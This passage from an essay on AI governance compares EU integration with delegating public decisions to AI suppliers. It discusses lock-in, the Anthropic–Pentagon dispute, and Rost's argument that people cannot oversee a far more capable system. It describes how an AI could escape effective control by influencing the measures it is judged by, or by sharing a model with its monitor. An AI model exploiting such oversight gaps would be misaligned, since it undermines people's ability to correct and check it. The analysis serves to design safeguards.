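Courts can also strengthen the centre, as the Court of Justice did in Europe. If a port dropped its AI system early, a court might make the port pay the supplier for the remaining years of its contract.

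Leaving an AI supplier is legally easier than leaving the EU was for Britain, because most contracts have an end date, but it can cost too much to be practical. Suppose a port pays €2 million a year for its system and a rival offers the same service for €1.5 million. The port has connected the system to 40 others, and moving each connection would cost €50,000, or €2 million in all. The port would need four years to recover that money, so a manager who plans three years ahead will stay, even though a new customer would choose the rival. The supplier can exploit this by raising its price or refusing to fix faults, as long as staying remains cheaper than leaving.

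Postfunctionalists argue that public opposition tends to grow when a central body touches people's identity and becomes an election issue. AI is already controversial, but people may object to the wrong systems. Albania's AI minister became world-famous while it was answering simple questions on a website. A scheduling program that slowly took over customs inspections would probably attract less attention, because few voters care how officials choose which containers to inspect. Voters who did object would have to blame a minister, since the program's supplier doesn't stand for election.

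The need for human staff is the brake that AI weakens most directly. The European Commission relies on national officials to apply its rules, and those officials can delay, complain or refuse. An AI system that both makes and enforces decisions has no such officials in between. It still needs engineers, electricians and chip makers, but there are fewer of them than the officials it replaced, and many work for the supplier.

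Human staff are not a reliable brake either. Some employees of Australia's welfare agency warned their managers that Robodebt's demands were wrong, but the scheme continued. Officials' dissent works best when someone outside their agency hears about it.

### Can people oversee a system they cannot follow?

Handing decisions to AI does not by itself mean losing control of them for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But people can use these only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

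Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, which he calls "cognitive comparability". Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, a parliament to judge whether an agency has done its job, and a court to tell whether the agency exceeded its powers. These checks could fail if the agency were far more intelligent than everyone else.

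Rost imagines a superintelligent system with one limited role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He finds that this arrangement fails at least four of six standards because the system is so much more capable than people. People could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its decisions. They would also struggle to keep its role limited, and they would depend on a single system whose failure could be catastrophic. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory.

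His most useful point is that several safeguards fail together when overseers cannot understand what an institution is doing. They can't judge its explanations, ask good questions or know when to dismiss anyone. Otherwise, weakness in one check need not weaken the others. If a central bank explains itself badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time.

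Suppose an agency faces three checks, and each misses one bad decision in ten. If they fail independently, only one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same experts, and miss bad decisions because those experts don't understand them, they all miss the same ones, and one in ten gets through. Adding a fourth check that relies on the same experts would make no difference.

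The example of central banks suggests that Rost's requirement is less strict than it sounds. Few voters could explain how buying bonds affects inflation, yet people hold central banks to account. Rost answers that legislators have staff economists who can judge the bank's work. In that case, voters don't need to match the bank's expertise as long as some independent experts can and voters have a reason to trust them.

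People can also judge results without understanding methods. A weak chess player can't follow a champion's reasoning but can see who won. When inflation in the euro area rose above 10 per cent in late 2022, anyone could see that it was far above the European Central Bank's 2 per cent target, although judging how much of this was the bank's fault took more expertise.

Rost accepts that judging by results is the most promising approach, but thinks it gets harder as the gap in ability grows. A very capable system might change so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measures people use to judge it. Even a simple measure can be misleading. If a berth-planning system cuts the waits of nine small ships by an hour each and makes one large ship wait five hours longer, the average wait falls by 24 minutes. The large ship's owner will complain,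 and officials can check the records. A system meant to prevent wars would be much harder to judge, since a year of peace might have nothing to do with the system. Rost therefore suggests limiting such systems to fields where people can assess the results.

Rost considers the objection that he assumes his conclusion, because a system he defines as beyond human understanding can't meet standards that require it. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the system's failure to meet the standard of public reasons still follows almost directly from his definition. His point about checks failing together is stronger, because it also applies to ordinary agencies that share the same few experts.

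Overseers could also use AI. In a simple version of what Forethought calls structured transparency, an existing watchdog would have an AI system read an institution's internal records, and people would review the most serious irregularities. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A more ambitious version would continuously compare records with public statements, inside a secure system where no person could read all the data.

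Giving the watchdog its own AI assistant could close much of the gap, because checking is often easier than doing. A program can confirm within seconds that a timetable never puts two ships in one berth, even if finding the best timetable took far longer. But the watchdog needs a reason to trust its assistant. If the assistant and the system it checks use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, and the watchdog has gained less than it thinks. Rost grants that several systems with different aims, each checking the others, might change some of his conclusions.

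Most of today's coordinating systems are far from Rost's imaginary case. People fail to oversee them for more ordinary reasons, such as trade secrets or a harbour master having 72 seconds to approve each schedule. More staff and a right to see the records would solve much of the problem.

### Does changing the supplier restore control?

Customers can buy general-purpose models from several companies or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a port runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't withdraw or alter that copy. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for planning berths but might matter for defence against hackers. The port would also need people who can run the model, and many customers buy from a supplier to avoid hiring them.

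The dispute between the American military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best recent test of how much control a customer has. The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Negotiations over the terms of use broke down in early 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* lists the two exceptions the company wanted: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts.

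The government's case was partly about who controlled the model. Frenkel (2026) reports that the government argued Anthropic could disable or alter its technology during a war to suit its own interests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's side called this "an operational veto" over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, and that a dissatisfied department could stop buying them.

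Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August 2026 a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found unlawful retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,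 thinks the court probably will.

The Pentagon could leave its supplier, but not immediately. The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts and began removing Claude, but Anthropic told the appeals court that it had to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians must disconnect each use of the model separately, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can work on classified systems. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, while government lawyers were defending the designation, officials were looking for a way to adopt Anthropic's newer Mythos model against cyber threats.

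The Pentagon announced a deal with a rival company, OpenAI, at about the time of the designation. Having a second supplier protects the Pentagon against one company's refusal, but if the new supplier can also change or withdraw its model, it has the same kind of influence the old one had. The Pentagon would gain more control by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, with staff who could test it.

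Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company can't expect to supply a critical system and keep control over its lawful military uses. This view has a good democratic reason behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But the two exceptions would also have limited what the government could do to its own citizens. If the government replaces a reluctant supplier with a compliant one, citizens who worry about surveillance gain nothing. Legislation would be a better safeguard than either company's terms, because it would bind the government whichever supplier it chose.

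The dispute may also weaken competition as a brake. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. If other suppliers expect the same treatment, they will be less likely to refuse, and competition between companies that all accept the same terms gives the public little protection. The Pentagon also has far more bargaining power than most customers because, unlike a small port that objects to its supplier's terms, it can threaten to shut a company out of a whole industry.

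### The record of Europe's formal safeguards

European governments also wrote specific limits into their treaties.

| Safeguard | Record in Europe | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Listed powers | Judges annulled a tobacco advertising ban in 2000, but governments often stretched broad clauses to cover new subjects | Contracts that name each permitted decision, and separate suppliers for separate fields |
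| Subsidiarity review | Parliaments objected successfully three times, and the Commission withdrew one proposal | A regular review of everything an agency has delegated |
| Opt-outs | Denmark kept its currency, but usually follows the euro area's interest rates | Staff who can still do the work themselves |
| Exit clause | Britain left, probably at a cost of several per cent of output | Rehearsed withdrawal |
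| Expiry date | The coal and steel treaty ended in 2002, but the European Community took over its tasks | Contracts that end unless the agency renews them |

Subsidiarity is the principle that the Union should act only where its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object that a draft law breaches this principle. Each country's parliament has two votes. Objections worth a third of all votes, or a quarter for police and criminal justice, trigger a "yellow card", which obliges the Commission to review the proposal but does not block it.

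The first yellow card came in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike, known as Monti II. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments in the Council. The second, in 2013, concerned a European public prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 a group of 20 countries went ahead without the rest. The third came in 2016, when parliaments, mostly in central and eastern Europe, objected to new pay rules for workers whom employers send abroad temporarily. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

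The yellow card has therefore been a weak brake. Legal scholars whom Rost cites found that even in the Monti II case, parliaments mostly objected to the law's content, not to its being made at the EU level. The procedure also covers only one proposal at a time, so a parliament can object that a new law goes too far but has no occasion to judge whether the Union's powers as a whole have grown too large.

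Expiry dates have a mixed record. The coal and steel treaty expired on schedule in July 2002, after 50 years. By then the members had a much wider treaty, so no government regained control of its coal or steel. The United States Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date forces people to reconsider a power, but by then officials may have come to depend on it.

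Rost's example of a time limit that worked is the Roman dictatorship of Cincinnatus in 458 BC. The office gave him almost unlimited power for up to six months, but he resigned after sixteen days, when the military crisis was over. He lived among people who expected him to give up power and could make him regret keeping it. An AI supplier whose emergency role is about to end might face little such pressure, so officials would need another way to run fuel and transport before the deadline.

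### Safeguards for stepwise delegation

Rost describes three ways a system's role could grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, an emergency might push it beyond its mandate, or the boundary between its task and the next might be unclear. He recommends a different remedy for each: limits that are hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide where the boundaries lie. The freight example combines all three, since good schedules lead to customs work, customs overlaps with freight, and a flood leads to emergency allocation.

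Using a different supplier in each field would limit how much power any one of them could accumulate and contain the damage if someone took over a system. The drawbacks are extra cost and awkward connections between systems. Suppliers with different brand names may also build their products on the same model, so an agency that wants independence has to ask which model each supplier uses and what would happen to their products if the model's developer withdrew it.

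An agency can test whether it could withdraw from an AI system by practising withdrawal. Suppose a port handles 100 ships in a normal week and runs for one week a year without its AI system. If it handles 85 ships in that week the first year and 60 the third, its ability to operate without the system is declining, and managers know this before they negotiate the next contract. A single week is a limited test, because staff can postpone maintenance or work overtime. A port could make the drill more realistic by running it at a busy time and without warning.

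These drills work only if someone still knows how to do the job. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A port that keeps 12 planners at €60,000 each would spend €720,000 a year on people it seldom needs. A rival that dismissed its planners could charge less, so voluntary commitments to keep them may not last. A regulator could stop rivals from gaining this advantage by requiring every port to keep a minimum number of planners and have them write real schedules often enough to stay in practice.

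A review of cumulative delegation would fill the main gap in the yellow card procedure. Each year, an agency could publish a list of every decision that AI systems make for it, along with who supplies each system, how often officials overrule it and how long it would take to replace. A parliament could then compare the whole arrangement with the one from five years earlier, and vote on the whole arrangement instead of the latest addition. The review would need the power to stop or reverse a delegation, since the yellow card procedure is weak in large part because the Commission is free to ignore a card. Even then, legislators might approve a long technical list without reading it.

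Forethought proposes "charter tech", technology that could help them understand how rules will work in practice. One version would read an organisation's constitution, policies or treaty, model who gains power and information, and forecast how people will behave under the rules. It would also look for ways to abuse the rules and suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intentions. Charter tech would also monitor an organisation's documents and warn people when a proposed rule looked likely to cause trouble.

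In the customs union example, such a tool might have forecast that once the country had joined, leaving would be worth 95 instead of 100, and that a common tax might follow. A country that believed the forecast could have refused to join or kept its own customs officers. Forecasts would help less when leaders already foresee the problem, as many did in the euro crisis.

The accuracy of charter tech is also unknown. Forethought suggests testing it on open-source projects and online communities that change their rules often, and comparing its forecasts with what happens. That would be a better test than asking a model to predict the effects of the 1957 treaty, because that history is already in the model's training data. But a tool that works for a software project with 50 members may do badly on a government, where the stakes are higher and more people have reason to hide their intentions.

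Forethought warns that anyone who can find weaknesses in a set of rules can also exploit them, so charter tech could help a company capture a regulator or a small group plan a coup. It thinks wide and open access would reduce this danger. Users would also rely on the tool's supplier for advice about relying on suppliers. A government could reduce this dependence by asking several unrelated systems and publishing their answers so that critics could test the reasoning.

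### The cost of too little coordination

All these brakes can also stop agreements that people need. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Bess (2022) argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI are dangers that countries can't manage separately. Each government fears that if it holds back, "someone else will beat us to it". Bess blames this competition for the limited success of earlier efforts, including the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic weapons and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

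Bess wants countries to build stronger global institutions in stages over the next century and a half, ending with a democratic and much more powerful United Nations. Western Europe is one of his main examples. In 1950 its countries were still recovering from war with one another, and about four decades later they signed the Maastricht Treaty. He compares small, deliberate changes to compound interest because they can add up to a revolution, and he hopes for the same accumulation that worries opponents of central power.

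Bess's proposal avoids one objection to integration by stealth, because he states the goal openly and wants people to work out the principles of the final system early, when voters could still reject it. But the people who approved the first stage would not be the ones living under the last. European integration was also less steady than compound interest. Some of its largest steps followed crises, and some of its boldest plans failed. Bess accepts that the larger transformation may not happen, so he also recommends smaller measures that would give people more time.

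The pace of AI is a more serious problem for Bess's plan. In 2022 he expected machines with a broad range of human abilities in 30 to 50 years. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, so governments may need agreements on it long before gradual reform produces the institutions he has in mind.

Forethought makes a similar case for coordination over a shorter period. Without coordination, developers have a reason to move as fast as they can, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. A company that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If each could verify that the other was testing too, both could wait without that risk. Forethought thinks some coordination technology will be necessary to get through the development of advanced AI safely.

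Refusing an agreement therefore also carries a risk. Suppose an AI arms race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A monitoring agreement would cut this to 4 per cent, but would add a 2 per cent chance of turning the monitor into a power that nobody can control. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the agreement is worth having, since it reduces the total risk from 10 per cent to about 6. It stops being worth having only if an uncontrollable monitor is more than three times as bad as the disaster. That is possible, because people might recover from some disasters but never be able to remove the monitor. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a government that considered only the risk of an uncontrollable monitor would always reject the agreement.

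The design of the agreement can change both risks. A monitor that only counts advanced chips has less power to abuse than one that can also switch them off, though it may be less able to stop a country that cheats. Governments could begin with counting, state the conditions under which they would consider giving the monitor more power, and keep inspectors who can do the work without the AI system. They would need to agree on this before an emergency, while each can still refuse without serious harm to itself.
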